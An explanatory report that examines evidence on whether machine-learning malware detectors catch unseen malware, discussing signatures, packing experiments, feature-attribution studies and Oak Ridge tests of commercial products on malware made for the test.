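# Do AI-based malware detectors recognise malware they have never seen?

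## How malware detectors decide and what makes a sample unseen

Malware is software written to do harm, for instance to steal passwords or to encrypt a company's files for ransom. Antivirus programs, which look for malware, go back to the late 1980s. Viruses were then so simple that a particular sequence of bytes identified each one, as LeDoux and Lakhotia recount in *Malware and Machine Learning* (2015). A stored pattern that identifies known malware is called a signature. Before a signature can protect customers, an analyst has to obtain the malware, study it, write the pattern, check that it does not match harmless software and send it out. Until then, the malware may get through.

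Machine learning is supposed to close that gap. Developers train a model, called a learned detector, on files labelled "malicious" or "benign" so that it can classify files outside that collection. Researchers have tried this since at least 1995, according to *A Survey of Machine Learning Methods and Challenges for Windows Malware Classification* (Raff and Nicholas, 2020). Part of the attraction is the number of unfamiliar files a detector has to classify. The survey cites a study of 100 million machines in which 94% of the applications appeared on only one machine, so a widely installed product encounters hundreds of millions of files that nobody has catalogued. The AV-TEST Institute, a German testing laboratory, counted more than 30 million new malware strains and unwanted programs in the first half of 2026, according to *FDM* (Vhito, Suaboot and colleagues, 2026).

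Vendors promise that detectors based on machine learning catch malicious programs for which no signature exists. A high test score does not prove this, because commercial products also use many other detection methods, and the test files can be new in several senses, some of which make them much harder to detect than others.

### How a scanner judges a file

The check that takes the least computation is a hash lookup. A hash function such as SHA-256 turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, and in practice two different files never produce the same string. The scanner computes a file's hash and looks for it in a list of known malware. *AntiViruses under the Microscope* (Botacin, Domingues and colleagues, 2022) examined the internals of the ten most popular Windows antivirus products and found that most also keep a list of known harmless software. A match on the malware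 list is about as certain as detection gets, but the lookup misses even slightly altered copies, because changing only the time stamp inside a program gives it a different hash.

Pattern rules can match a wider range of files. They are commonly written in YARA, where a rule has two main parts: a set of strings to look for and a condition that states which of them a file must contain. The strings may have gaps. One example in the YARA documentation matches the bytes F4 23, then any four to six bytes, then 62 B4, so a single line matches some 280 trillion different byte sequences. The condition can also require a certain file size or a string at a certain position. The Eclectic Light Company's *Yara rules* (2025) explains a real rule from XProtect, the malware scanner built into macOS. The rule matches Mac executables smaller than 5 MB that contain either of two byte strings, one of which has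 wildcards. Botacin and colleagues found traces of YARA in the products of Avast, Norton and Trend Micro. They describe modern signatures as recipes, in which the scanner may have to undo packing (compression or encryption that hides a program's contents until it runs) before it compares bytes.

A heuristic is a hand-written rule that scores suspicious traits instead of matching one known threat. Packing is one such trait, but it is an unreliable sign of malware. LeDoux and Lakhotia point out that legitimate developers also pack programs, to make them smaller or to protect trade secrets, so a scanner that blocked every packed file would block legitimate software too.

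Next, a learned static model scores the file from its contents without running it. The model receives those contents as a row of numbers, called features. *EMBER2024* (Joyce, Zak and colleagues, 2025), a public collection of data on 3.2 million files for training and testing detectors, describes each Windows program with 2,568 features. They include the file's size, how often each byte value occurs, how random the bytes look, counts for 76 telling text patterns, details of the digital certificate and 88 kinds of warning that software can produce when it reads the structure of a damaged or odd file. Training sets the model's weights, so nobody specifies which combinations of features are bad. The model returns a score, and the vendor chooses the score above which the product blocks the file.

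Some programs can be identified as malware only when they run. Dynamic analysis examines what a program does, such as which files it changes, which network connections it opens and which other programs it starts. A product can do this in an emulator that imitates a computer, in an isolated machine called a sandbox, or on the user's own machine while the program is already running. This is solid evidence of what the program did in that run. But each run follows only one path through the code, and LeDoux and Lakhotia note that the program may behave differently in another run on another machine.

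Finally, the scanner can send the file's hash, a description of the file or the whole file to the vendor's servers, which hold more up-to-date lists and larger models than a laptop can. The order of these checks can vary. Botacin and colleagues traced Avast's product and found that it first checked a record of its own earlier scans, then checked the file's reputation on the company's server, and then applied local signatures and heuristics, with emulation as a fallback.

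Microsoft's *Detonating a bad rabbit* (2017) describes how one new file passed through these layers. Bad Rabbit was ransomware that broke out in Russia and Ukraine on 24 October 2017. At 11:17 local time a user in St Petersburg downloaded it, believing it was a Flash update. Windows Defender, the antivirus program that comes with Windows, rated the file suspicious and queried the cloud, where the first models' scores were not high enough to block it. Defender then uploaded the file, and a neural network put the probability of malware at 81.6%. Microsoft's default threshold was 90%, to avoid blocking legitimate programs, so the ransomware ran. Meanwhile the servers had started the file in a sandbox, and a model that used both its contents and its behaviour put the probability at 90.7%. When a tenth customer downloaded the file at 11:31, Defender blocked it, and from then on the file could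 be blocked by its hash alone.

### One verdict, many engines

Microsoft chose the Bad Rabbit example itself, but the case shows one difficulty in testing such products. If a tester had tried the file on Defender at 11:20, a learned model would have missed it. At noon, Defender would have detected the same file, but through a hash lookup rather than the learned model.

Most test reports give only the final verdict. Microsoft's current documentation lists sixteen engines for Defender, eight on the device and eight in the cloud, and half of them have machine learning in their names. A report that Defender blocked a file doesn't show which engine blocked it. Two laboratories could also test the same product on the same files and get different scores because they used different settings. In the versions that Botacin and colleagues installed, Kaspersky's product had cloud scans turned off by default,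 and Avast's scanned only parts of each file unless the user set up a custom scan.

Attempts to separate the layers from outside give rough figures. Botacin and colleagues estimated that between 25% and 40% of detections, depending on the engine, relied on the contents of one particular section of the file. They reasonably attributed this share to signatures, though a learned model that relied heavily on one section would produce the same result. Ponte, Demetrio and colleagues (2025), in *Demystifying the Role of Rule-based Detection in AI Systems*, built their own pipeline, so they could measure the rule layer alone. About 2,700 public YARA rules caught 24% of the malware in their main collection and 34% of a set from April 2022, three months later, and wrongly flagged about 1% of benign files in both. Some of the rules may have been written after that date, so the higher figure for later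 malware doesn't show that rules can catch malware newer than they are. The experiment does show that a rule layer changes which files the model behind it has to classify. A quarter to a third of the malware never reaches the model, and the files that do are a different mix from the one its developers usually train it on.

### Signatures are a matter of degree

Signatures can detect some new malware, so that ability is not exclusive to learned models. A rule based on code that its target shares with other programs will also match those programs, including ones written later. Apple's *Understand how XProtect works* states that its rules are more generic than a file hash and so can find variants that Apple has not seen. ESET's *DNA Detections* describes signatures ranging from hashes of single files to complex definitions of malicious behaviour, and the company says the latter can identify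 previously unknown malware. Neither document gives figures for how often this happens.

A wider rule is more likely to match harmless files. For *Mining the YARA Ecosystem*, Dectot–Le Monnier de Gouville, Hamdaqa and Chouchen (2026) collected 8.4 million copies of public YARA rules, found about 94,000 distinct rules among them, and ran the more widely shared of these on real files. One rule looked for little more than text in base64, a common way of writing binary data as letters and digits, and produced 1,337 false alarms. Another rule, which combined specific code bytes with requirements on the file's structure, caught a good deal of malware and raised no false alarms.

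Software can also write the rules. *AutoPYara* (Ninan, Nguyen and colleagues, 2026) improves on an existing program that takes a group of related malicious files, finds byte sequences that are frequent among them and rare in benign software, groups these sequences with a clustering algorithm and outputs a YARA rule. The rule is a signature by anyone's definition, but a machine-learning method selected its contents. LeDoux and Lakhotia count any means of deciding that a program is malware as a signature, including learned models. A separate literature addresses the stronger claim that learned detectors do in substance match signatures. In test results, "no signature existed for this file" may mean that the file's hash was on no list or, a much stronger claim, that no rule of any kind matched it.

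### Four ways for a file to be new

In the weakest sense, a sample is "unseen" if its hash is on no list of known files. Millions of files meet this standard every month, but a new hash is almost no evidence of what a file does, and its behaviour may not be new. LeDoux and Lakhotia write that very few unique malicious files are truly novel, because malware authors reuse code like any other programmers.

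A new variant differs in substance from earlier files but belongs to a known malware family, a group of malicious programs that share code or origin. Raff and Nicholas give the example of the Conficker family, which spread in 2008 and 2009 and went through five major revisions. According to Ninan and colleagues, most of the malware that threatens users consists of new variants. In the training and test data of EMBER2024, twelve of the 6,787 families account for 34% of the malicious files.

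A new family shares no such ancestry with anything in the collection. It is harder for a detector to recognise, though how hard depends on what it has in common with older families. Bad Rabbit had a new name in October 2017, but it held files to ransom, as WannaCry had earlier that year. Antivirus companies also disagree about family names, and malware authors copy code from one another, so whether a program belongs to a new family can depend on who labels it.

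In the strongest sense, a sample is unseen when it uses a new malicious technique, doing harm or spreading in a way that earlier malware did not. The first network worms, for example, travelled from machine to machine on their own, whereas older viruses had to attach themselves to another program. A worm would have few of the features that a detector learns from infected host programs. New techniques are rare, so a test set drawn from an ordinary stream of malware may contain none.

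A file can also be new to a model, to a vendor or to the world. It is new to a model if it was absent from the training data, which a researcher can easily arrange even with malware that every vendor has known for years. It is new to a vendor if the company had neither the file nor a rule that matches it. EMBER2024 contains 6,315 malicious files that come close to being new to vendors. None of the roughly 70 antivirus products on VirusTotal, a website that scans files for its users, flagged them at first, but at least five unrelated products did so a month or more later. These files are not necessarily new to a model, which could have trained on a close relative. Joyce and colleagues drew them from all 64 weeks of collection, including the 52 weeks that supplied the training data, and removed near-duplicates (files almost identical to another) only within the same week. A file is new to the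 world, as Bad Rabbit was at 11:17, only until somebody submits it.

In this report, a naive sample is a file that neither the detector nor its maker had encountered before the test. Many studies use "zero-day" or "never-before-seen" instead. In security, "zero-day" can also mean an attack through a software flaw that the software's maker does not yet know about, and many naive samples use no such flaw.

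### How the scores hide the new files

Suppose a tester gives a detector 100 malicious and 900 benign files, and it flags 80 of the malicious ones and 9 of the benign. Three measures describe the result:

- Recall is the share of malicious files that the detector flags: 80 of 100, or 80%.
- Precision is the share of flagged files that are in fact malicious: 80 of 89, or about 90%.
- The false positive rate is the share of benign files that the detector wrongly flags: 9 of 900, or 1%.

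Precision depends on the mix of files. If the same detector scans 10 malicious and 10,000 benign files, a mix closer to that on an office computer, it will flag about 8 of the malicious files and 100 of the benign ones, and precision will drop to 7%. Recall and the false positive rate also have to be reported together, because a detector that flagged every unfamiliar file would have perfect recall on new malware but be useless.

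Recall has a mix problem of its own, within the malicious files. Divide them into groups, for instance by how new they are. If w is a group's share of all malicious files and r is the detector's recall on that group, then

overall recall = w₁r₁ + w₂r₂ + … + wₙrₙ

This holds for any detector, because each product is the fraction of all malicious files that the detector caught in that group. A group with a small share can therefore hardly change the total. The invented example below shows one detector's results on two tests of 1,000 malicious files each, where each group's recall is the same in both tests.

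| Malicious files | Recall | Test A: files | Test A: flagged | Test B: files | Test B: flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Known files | 100% | 600 | 600 | 200 | 200 |
| New variants of known families | 96% | 350 | 336 | 300 | 288 |
| New families | 30% | 50 | 15 | 500 | 150 |
| All | | 1,000 | 951 (95.1%) | 1,000 | 638 (63.8%) |

The detector scores 95.1% in test A even though it misses seven in ten files from new families. If it had missed all of them, it would still have scored 93.6%.

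Real test sets can be more lopsided than test A. The EMBER2024 test set has 606,000 files, half of them malicious. Joyce and colleagues count 2,709 files from 75 families that do not occur in the training data, which is 0.9% of the malware. The true share is probably higher, because the count leaves out files without a family label and families with fewer than ten files in the test set. At a share of 0.9%, a model that catches 99% of the other malware would have an overall recall of 99.0% if it caught every file from the 75 new families and 98.1% if it caught none of them.

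The remedy is to report recall on the new files separately and to test enough of them for a precise estimate. In test A, the detector caught 15 of 50 new files, which gives a 95% confidence interval of about 19% to 44% for recall on new families.

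## The argument that learned detectors are signature matchers, and what their features show

LeDoux and Lakhotia count learned models as signatures by definition, so evidence cannot contradict their view. Smith, Carbajal and colleagues (2020), most of them at Sandia National Laboratories in the United States, made a testable claim in *Mind the Gap*. They reviewed the datasets and features that researchers used to train detectors, and concluded that most approaches are "an efficient method for learning signatures" and have only a limited ability to recognise unseen malware.

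The group was initially puzzled that it saw few published detectors in deployed security systems, despite their near-perfect scores. The observation about deployment was doubtful even in 2020, since Microsoft had used a neural network on Bad Rabbit in 2017. But the argument depends instead on what the features describe, where the labels come from and how easy the datasets are.

### The case that detectors learn signatures

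Most features describe a program's form, not its behaviour. Byte counts, header fields and section sizes are properties of the file, and Smith and colleagues consider it unreasonable to expect a model to learn behaviour from data that contains none. They extend the criticism to some data from running programs. Malrec, a collection of 66,301 recorded malware runs, preserves each run in full, but its makers trained their model on counts of dictionary words that appeared in memory. The model distinguished malware families with a median F1 score (a combination of precision and recall) of 97.2%. Smith and colleagues consider this signature learning too, because a word count without context does not describe an action.

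The labels usually come from VirusTotal. Researchers often label a file malicious if most antivirus products flag it, and discard the files on which the products disagree. This leaves the malware that existing products detect most easily. The group argues that a model trained on it will learn to replicate those products.

Such datasets also make detection look easy. In one study that the group reviewed, Raman used only seven numbers per file and caught 98.6% of malware, with a false positive rate of 5.7%. The numbers included the program's version number and the size of its debug directory, which helps developers trace errors. All the benign files came with Windows, so the model may have learned to tell Microsoft's programs from other programs. On EMBER, the 2017 predecessor of EMBER2024, one model caught 99.4% of malware at a false positive rate of 1%. EMBER's creators thought the files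 too easy to classify and later released a harder version.

The group met the same problem in its own work. It wanted a model that would find traces of malware in the Windows Registry, a database of settings where a program can arrange to start with the computer. A company's network supplied about 136,000 distinct entries, and running malware in a sandbox produced another 200. At first the researchers counted an entry as benign if it occurred on many machines. The model reached an AUC of 0.99 (the probability that it scores a random malicious item above a random benign one, where 0.5 is chance). But a crude rule that only checked whether the words "windows", "system" and "program" were absent reached 0.85. Most of the widespread entries belonged to Windows itself, and the model had learned to recognise system folders.

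The researchers then counted every entry that malware had not modified as benign. The crude rule's score fell to 0.53, barely better than chance, but the model still reached 0.96. They suspect this figure is also optimistic. Even so, the result is a problem for the general argument, because the model kept most of its performance without the obvious shortcut.

### Where the premises fall short of the conclusion

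Smith and colleagues put the point about features in mathematical form. A label Y depends on the features x through Y = f(x) + ε, where ε is noise, and a model's expected squared error on new data is

error = bias² + variance + σ²

Bias is the model's systematic error, variance is the error that comes from the particular training files, and σ² is the error that no model can remove because the features lack the necessary information. They write that missing information about behaviour belongs in σ².

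However, σ² cannot be larger than the total error. If a model catches 99.4% of EMBER's malware with 1% false alarms, then σ² is small for files of that kind, and their form contains nearly all the information needed to label them. The objection must instead be that the relation between form and label in the training data may not hold for other files. That is a reasonable worry, but it is an empirical question that cannot be answered just by knowing that the features are "syntactic".

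A pattern in a file's form can match new malware because malware authors reuse code and because programs that do the same thing often need the same functions. A program that encrypts documents, for example, needs functions for opening and rewriting files, and the names of those functions often appear in its list of imports. However, *On Malware Diversity and Similarity* (Vitale, 2025) describes how packing and deliberate modification make variants of one family look different, while shared packers and compilers make unrelated families look alike. A model that relies on form may therefore miss a new variant of a known family and detect malware from an unrelated one.

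The premise about labels has a similar gap. During training, a model receives the antivirus products' verdicts but not the rules behind them, and must reproduce those verdicts from its own features. The boundary it learns between malicious and benign files can therefore differ from the products' rules, and it may flag files that no rule matches. The verdicts are also based on more than signatures. Vendors run files in sandboxes, analysts examine them, and products that miss a file at first may flag it later, as happened with some of the malware in EMBER2024. A model does inherit any mistakes that the products share, along with the bias towards obvious cases. Researchers have since tested the premise more directly by leaving whole families or all signature-matched files out of the training data.

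Finally, easy datasets weaken the evidence for generalisation, but they are not evidence against it. If seven numbers are enough for a high score on a dataset, a high score there does not show whether a larger model would also handle harder files.

### What each hypothesis predicts

The signature hypothesis and its rival, that detectors learn traits malicious programs share, lead to different expectations about new files. Many of the examples in *Mind the Gap* fit neither hypothesis. A model that separates Microsoft's programs from all others has learned an accidental difference between two collections of files, rather than a pattern from particular malware or a trait of malicious programs in general. Machine-learning researchers call this a shortcut or a spurious correlation.

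| What the model has learned | New variants of known families | New families | Unfamiliar benign programs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patterns specific to known malware | Catches those that keep the pattern | Misses most, unless they share code with known malware | Rarely flags them |
| Traits common to malicious programs | Catches most | Catches many | Rarely flags them |
| Accidental differences between the training collections | Catches those that differ from the benign collection in the same way | Catches those that differ in the same way | Flags those that differ in the same way |

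High recall on new families would count against the signature hypothesis, but it would not establish that the model recognises malice. A model that treats everything unlike Microsoft's software as malware will catch a new family and also block a small company's accounting program. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs the false positive rate on benign programs from sources outside the training data, which few studies report.

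### Packed files as a test

Packing changes a program's form but not its behaviour, so it is a convenient way to test what a static model depends on. Packing is also common. *When Malware is Packin' Heat* (Aghakhani, Gritti and colleagues, 2020) reports that, in three years of files from a security company, about 75% of the malicious files were packed, as were up to half of the benign ones in some periods.

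Their main collection held 50,724 Windows programs that circulated in 2017: 4,396 unpacked benign files, 12,647 packed benign files and 33,681 packed malicious files. They also ran these programs through nine commercial or free packers, producing about 291,000 more files whose packer they knew for certain. They extracted about 56,500 static features from each file and trained random forests, which combine the votes of many decision trees.

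When all the malware in the training data was packed and none of the benign software was, the model wrongly flagged 23.4% of packed benign files, against 2.6% of unpacked ones. A more extreme experiment used four packers for the benign training files and the other five for the malicious ones, then swapped them for the test. The model's accuracy was between 0.01% and 12.57%, depending on which packers were in each group, compared with 50% for guessing, so it had learned to recognise the packers and almost nothing else.

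A static model can still distinguish packed malware from packed benign files in many cases. When the benign and malicious files in both the training and test sets had been through the same packer, the model wrongly flagged between 3.5% and 9.9% of the benign files and missed between 2.7% and 8.9% of the malware. Packers leave parts of the original file readable, such as the headers of embedded resources. Raff and Nicholas took the study as evidence that machine learning can classify packed files if the packers are not too novel and the training data covers them properly.

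The researchers tested that condition by training on eight packers and testing on the ninth, with 5,235 benign and 5,235 malicious files in each test.

| Packer left out of training | Recall | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Petite | 95.5% | 5.2% |
| MPRESS | 95.5% | 5.4% |
| Themida | 96.7% | 6.2% |
| PELock | 96.3% | 7.3% |
| UPX | 95.7% | 11.2% |
| Obsidium | 96.7% | 17.4% |
| tElock | 98.0% | 43.7% |
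| PECompact | 97.9% | 47.5% |
| kkrunchy | 97.5% | 83.1% |

Recall never fell below 95%. A detector that only stored patterns of known malware should have missed files when an unfamiliar packer disturbed those patterns, but this one flagged harmless programs instead. It had learned to treat certain byte sequences from the headers of CAB files, a Windows archive format that installers often contain, as a mark of harmless software, because they occurred in 39% of the benign files and 4% of the malicious ones in the original collection. Few of the programs that tElock and PECompact managed to pack had such headers, and kkrunchy removed the version information, another mark of harmless software, so the model misclassified benign files as malicious.

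The recall figures need some caution because the malware in this test was not necessarily new, even though the packers were. Aghakhani and colleagues ran each program through several packers, so a malicious program in the test set may also have been in the training data under a different packer.

The direction of the errors also varied. When the researchers trained the model on their own packed files and tested it on packed programs that circulated in 2017, the false positive rate was only 7.3%, but the model missed about 42% of the malware. Malware authors often write their own packers, and training on nine packing products apparently did not prepare the model for those. This second failure is closer to what the signature hypothesis predicts.

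Commercial products did worse. In February 2019 the researchers submitted 6,000 benign and 6,000 malicious files per packer to VirusTotal and recorded the verdicts of six engines whose makers described them as static machine learning. The engines flagged between 67% and 92% of the benign files. For every engine and each of the nine packers, the rate for malicious files was within two percentage points of the rate for benign ones, so the verdicts were practically useless for telling the two apart. The other engines on VirusTotal had similarly high error rates, so the problem was not specific to machine learning. The engines tested are also more than seven years old, which makes the experiment a poor guide to current products.

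It did expose a problem with the labels, and on this point the evidence supports *Mind the Gap*. If antivirus products flag harmless packed programs, researchers who take labels from VirusTotal will train models on the same mistake.

### Why a later study found no effect of packing

Dambra, Han and colleagues (2023), in *Decoding the Secrets of Machine Learning in Windows Malware Classification*, reached a conclusion that seems to contradict all this. They collected 67,000 malicious Windows programs from VirusTotal between August 2021 and March 2022, 100 from each of 670 families, and 16,611 benign programs from Chocolatey, a catalogue of Windows software. They extracted most of their static features the way Aghakhani and colleagues did, and also trained random forests. With static features alone, the detector had a precision of 95.6% and a recall of 95.7%.

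For each family, they compared the share of packed files with the model's accuracy. If packing hindered detection, the model should have been less accurate on heavily packed families. The correlation was 0.015, where 0 means no linear relation and 1 means a perfect one. For the separate task of naming a file's family, the correlation was 0.0001.

Several differences in design can explain the disagreement. The most important is that Dambra and colleagues divided the files at random and did not withhold any packer from training. The model had therefore usually trained on other files from the same family and with the same packer as each test file. Aghakhani and colleagues also obtained good results under those conditions.

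The correlation also covers only malware. Most of the performance loss in the withheld-packer tests came from false alarms on benign files, which a comparison between malware families leaves out. A model that flagged every packed file would show no harm from packing by this measure.

The two studies also identified packed files differently. Dambra and colleagues used tools that recognise known packers, and these found packing in 22% of the malware. They call this a lower bound because such tools can miss custom packers. Aghakhani and colleagues had also watched programs unpack themselves in a sandbox. If many of the files Dambra and colleagues counted as unpacked were in fact packed, their packed and unpacked groups were less distinct than they seemed, which would shrink any correlation towards zero. UPX, a simple packer, alone accounted for 14% of the malware, and leaving it out of training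 had done only moderate harm in the earlier study.

Dambra and colleagues measured how much each type of feature contributed to the random forest's decisions, separately for packed and unpacked files. Short byte sequences accounted for 49% of the total in unpacked files and 62% in packed ones. Sequences of processor instructions, which packing hides, accounted for 23% in unpacked files and 8% in packed ones. The researchers suggest that the byte sequences may act like signatures for packed files. This is close to the position of *Mind the Gap*, which was based on inspecting a list of features rather than measuring a model.

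They also tested the model on 18,000 malicious files from 1,500 families that were absent from the training data. It detected 81.5% of them, while a model that used features recorded at run time detected 89.8%. A static model trained on only 70 families detected 55.6% of the files from new families, and the figure rose with almost every increase in the number of training families. Dambra and colleagues write that static features are "unable to capture samples from unknown families", but a recall of 81.5% is too high to support so strong a claim. A detector that had stored only patterns specific to its training families should have done much worse.

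But the test does not establish that the model recognised malice. All 18,000 files were malicious, so the test could not measure the false positive rate on unfamiliar benign software. The malicious training files came from a stream of suspicious uploads and the benign ones from Chocolatey, a curated catalogue, so a model that had only learned what Chocolatey programs look like would also flag most new families. At least 20 antivirus products detected each test file, so these were not samples that existing detectors had missed. The family boundaries are also uncertain. When the researchers fetched new antivirus reports 54 days after their collection ended, 9.7% of the files they had gathered up to then had moved to a different family.

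### Which parts of a file decide the verdict

Feature attribution is a more direct approach, which estimates how much each feature contributed to a trained model's decisions. Mohammed and Zhang (2026), in *Beyond the Wrapper*, applied it to the collection of Aghakhani and colleagues. They drew sets of 8,792 files, half benign and half packed malware, and varied the benign half in six steps from entirely unpacked to entirely packed. On each set they trained a neural network called TabNet. They then used TRUSTEE, which builds a small decision tree that imitates the network, and ranked the features in that tree. They looked up the top features in the files to see what they were.

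When none of the benign files were packed, the top feature in four of five runs was the string QQSV. These letters are the text form of four consecutive processor instructions that Microsoft's compiler often produces. They occurred in 69% of the benign files but only about 8% of the packed malware, where packing had hidden the code. Once the benign half included packed files, the top features were mainly byte sequences from digital certificates, which identify a program's publisher. In the set where 40% of the benign files were packed, one such sequence occurred in 63% of benign files and 4% of malicious ones. Certificate sequences remained the top features even when every file was packed.

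Mohammed and Zhang judged that 85% to 90% of the important features had nothing to do with malicious behaviour. XGBoost, a different type of model, relied on the same kinds of features, so the cause is probably in the data. The experiment also shows that removing one shortcut may not be enough, because a model trained on the corrected data can learn to use another.

Some of these findings depend on the method, because a small tree can only approximate a large model. When Mohammed and Zhang repeated the analysis on EMBER, a single feature had an importance of 100% in two of the three runs they list. In one of those runs, the feature was whether the file imports GetDC, an ordinary Windows function for drawing on the screen. That feature alone is unlikely to explain the model's accuracy of more than 95%, so the tree probably left out most of what the model used.

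The certificate result also makes it less clear which features should count as spurious. A certificate does not describe what a program does, but most legitimate companies sign their software and most malware authors do not, and this may well remain true of next year's malware. Aghakhani and colleagues mention that the well-known malware Stuxnet and Flame had valid signatures, so a certificate is imperfect evidence. Relying on it mainly hurts benign programs without one, such as those of hobbyists and small developers. By contrast, the only plausible reason for QQSV to indicate harmlessness is that the packed files in the experiment were all malicious.

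In *Empirical Quantification of Spurious Correlations in Malware Detection*, Perasso, Lozza and colleagues (2025) define spurious features as those that matter to a model's decision although experts know them to be useless. They studied two end-to-end networks, which read a file's raw bytes instead of features chosen by people. Both networks relied on the empty space that compilers leave in a program, at the expense of the compiled code. This space does nothing when the program runs, so it is a clearer example of a spurious feature than certificates are. However, the dataset was small, and the researchers aimed to rank the two networks by how far they depend on such features, not to measure recall on new malware.

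Detectors do not always learn a misleading cue in their data. *Trouble With Time* (2026) examined the compile timestamp, the date that a compiler writes into a program, which is sometimes plainly false. The researchers trained a classifier to recognise files with obviously bad timestamps in EMBER2024 and calculated how much each group of features contributed to its output. They then correlated these contributions with the malware scores of three of the original EMBER2024 detectors, separately for all files, benign files and malicious files. The nine correlations for each group of features varied widely, and their range included zero for all but one group. The detectors therefore did not consistently rely on the timestamp cue, although this evidence is indirect and the wide ranges leave room for some dependence in particular detectors.

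### Static features that carry over to new malware

Attribution identifies the features a model uses, but it can't establish whether they will still work on future files. To find that out, researchers have to remove features and test the model on newer malware. Montaruli, Oliveri and colleagues (2026) did this for macOS in *The Role of Domain-Specific Features in Malware Detection*. They trained a detector on 4,578 features from 41,129 programs, 29,716 of them malicious. Most of the features were generic, such as byte counts, section sizes and the names of system functions. Only 62 were exclusive to macOS. These covered the state of the program's certificates, whether it arranges to start at login, and its entitlements, which are the permissions it declares to use protected data or switch off certain security measures.

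On files from the original collection, the detector did about as well without the macOS features as with them. The researchers then tested both versions on 9,000 programs that appeared on VirusTotal between September and November 2024. The full detector caught 99.5% of the malware at a false positive rate of 1%. Without the macOS features, detection performance fell by 15.92%.

The generic features worked well enough on known malware but noticeably worse on newer files, as *Mind the Gap* would suggest. But the features that closed this gap were also static. Entitlements are part of a file's form, but they also limit what the program may do when it runs, so form and behaviour are less separate than the argument assumes. However, Montaruli and colleagues selected the newer programs by date, and many of them may be variants of families already in the detector's training data.

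## Experiments with malware made for the test

Malware collected from circulation is a poor test of whether a detector can recognise new malware, because someone has already found it and antivirus companies may have the same files or closely related ones. Researchers can partly avoid this problem by using malware made for the test and keeping it on a network with no outside connection.

If malware is written for a test and never leaves an isolated network, security vendors have no copy of it, so they can't have listed its hash or written a signature specifically for it. A detector that flags the file must be responding to something more general, which could be a signature for reused code, a heuristic, a learned trait of malicious programs, or just the file's unfamiliarity. The test should therefore also include known malware, to measure how far recall falls on new files, and unfamiliar benign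 programs, to check whether the detector flags files just for being unfamiliar.

Researchers at Oak Ridge National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, ran two experiments on commercial products using malware made for the test. Both experiments also included known malware, but the researchers did not report results for a separate group of unfamiliar benign programs in either one.

### Four products on an isolated network

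In *Beyond the Hype*, Bridges, Oesch and colleagues (2020) tested four products for an unnamed organisation. The vendors supplied licences on condition of anonymity. Two products were endpoint detectors, which run on the user's computer. One used only signatures and the other, according to its maker, only machine learning. The other two products inspected files as they passed through the network. The static one combined learned models with signatures, and the dynamic one ran each file in a sandbox and passed the results to a learned model.

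The two endpoint products make the most informative pair, because they supposedly had no method in common.

The test ran on the National Cyber Range, a closed network with simulated users, websites and mail servers. The researchers delivered 3,536 files, 2,554 of them malicious and 982 benign. Most of the malicious files came from VirusShare, a public malware collection, so the vendors may well have had them already. Another 403 malicious files were Windows executables (program files) that were made for the test and had never been on a system with internet access.

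The table compares recall on these 403 files with recall on 800 public malicious executables, half 32-bit and half 64-bit. The last column shows recall on the new files divided by recall on the public ones.

| Product | Recall on public executables | Recall on new executables | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Signature, endpoint | 36.9% | 3.5% | 0.09 |
| Learned, endpoint | 81.6% | 48.6% | 0.60 |
| Learned, network, static | 76.2% | 39.5% | 0.52 |
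| Learned, network, sandbox | 70.0% | 55.3% | 0.79 |

The learned products caught about twice as many of the public executables as the signature product did, and more than eleven times as many of the new ones (between 159 and 223 files, compared with 14). A detector that only stored patterns of known malware should have done about as badly on the new files as the signature product, so this is substantial evidence against the simplest form of the signature hypothesis. The learned products still missed roughly half of the new files.

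Their advantage disappeared across all file types combined. The signature product had a recall of 34.2% and the learned endpoint product 33.9%, because the learned one flagged no Office, PDF or Java files. Combined, the four products missed about 37% of the malware.

Bridges and colleagues also simulated a year's costs for a network of 1,000 computers on which 1.16% of files were malicious. The total was $2.10 million with the signature product and $2.39 million with the learned endpoint product. Most of the difference came from staff time spent on false alarms, because the signature product had none. They priced every missed file at $2,000, whether it was new or years old.

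### Eight detectors and 100,000 files

The US Navy then paid for a much larger test, a competition described in *AI ATAC 1* (Bridges, Weber and colleagues, 2023). Four vendors entered endpoint products that used machine learning. The researchers added the sandbox-based network product from *Beyond the Hype*, a trained algorithm from a security company, and two signature products as baselines. They again withheld all names.

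The researchers tested each detector on 50,000 malicious and 50,000 benign files. For every endpoint trial, they started a fresh virtual machine with the product installed, delivered one file and waited about 90 seconds. They then ran or opened the file and waited again, so the product could flag it both before and after it started. The 800,000 trials would have taken about four and a half years if run one after another, but with some 2,000 virtual machines running at once, they took about 15 hours per detector.

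The malware included about 1,000 new executables and about 26,000 public ones.

| Detector | Recall on public executables | Recall on new executables | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tool 1, learned | 80.7% | 45.5% | 0.56 |
| Tool 2, learned | 87.9% | 40.1% | 0.46 |
| Tool 3, learned | 59.8% | 38.1% | 0.64 |
| Tool 4, learned | 71.0% | 27.8% | 0.39 |
| Network sandbox, learned | 90.8% | 59.4% | 0.65 |
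| Algorithm, learned | 93.6% | 59.7% | 0.64 |
| Baseline 1, signature | 68.2% | 3.8% | 0.06 |
| Baseline 2, signature | 76.6% | 4.4% | 0.06 |

On new malware, the learned detectors kept 39% to 65% of the recall they had on public malware, while the signature products kept about 6%. The competition allowed entrants to combine signatures with machine learning, so some of the learned detectors' results on public malware may have come from signatures. Signatures are less likely to explain their results on the new files, because the signature-only products detected so few of them.

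The new files may have been harder to detect for reasons other than being new, such as the kind of program they were, and neither paper matched them with public files of the same kind. The ratio therefore does not show how much of a tool's performance comes from memorised files. Tool 4's 0.39, for example, does not mean that 61% of its detections of public malware were memorised.

Detection times are weak evidence that each product used the same component to judge new and public files. If a product recognised public files by a quick hash lookup and left only unfamiliar files to a slower model, its alerts for new files should have arrived later. Tool 1 took a median of 36 seconds for new executables and 33 for public ones, Tool 4 took 47 and 50, and the other two endpoint tools took a second or less for both. However, a static model can be too fast to cause a noticeable delay.

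The competition also provides a real case of the mix problem in overall recall. About 3.7% of the malicious executables were new. For Baseline 2, the formula for weighted recall gives

overall recall = 0.037 × 4.4% + 0.963 × 76.6% = 73.9%

which is the figure that Bridges and colleagues report for this product on all malicious executables. Tool 3 scored only 59.0%, although it caught almost nine times as many of the new files. A buyer who saw only the overall scores would choose the signature product. With the same recall on each group, Tool 3 would overtake it only if new files made up more than a third of all malicious executables.

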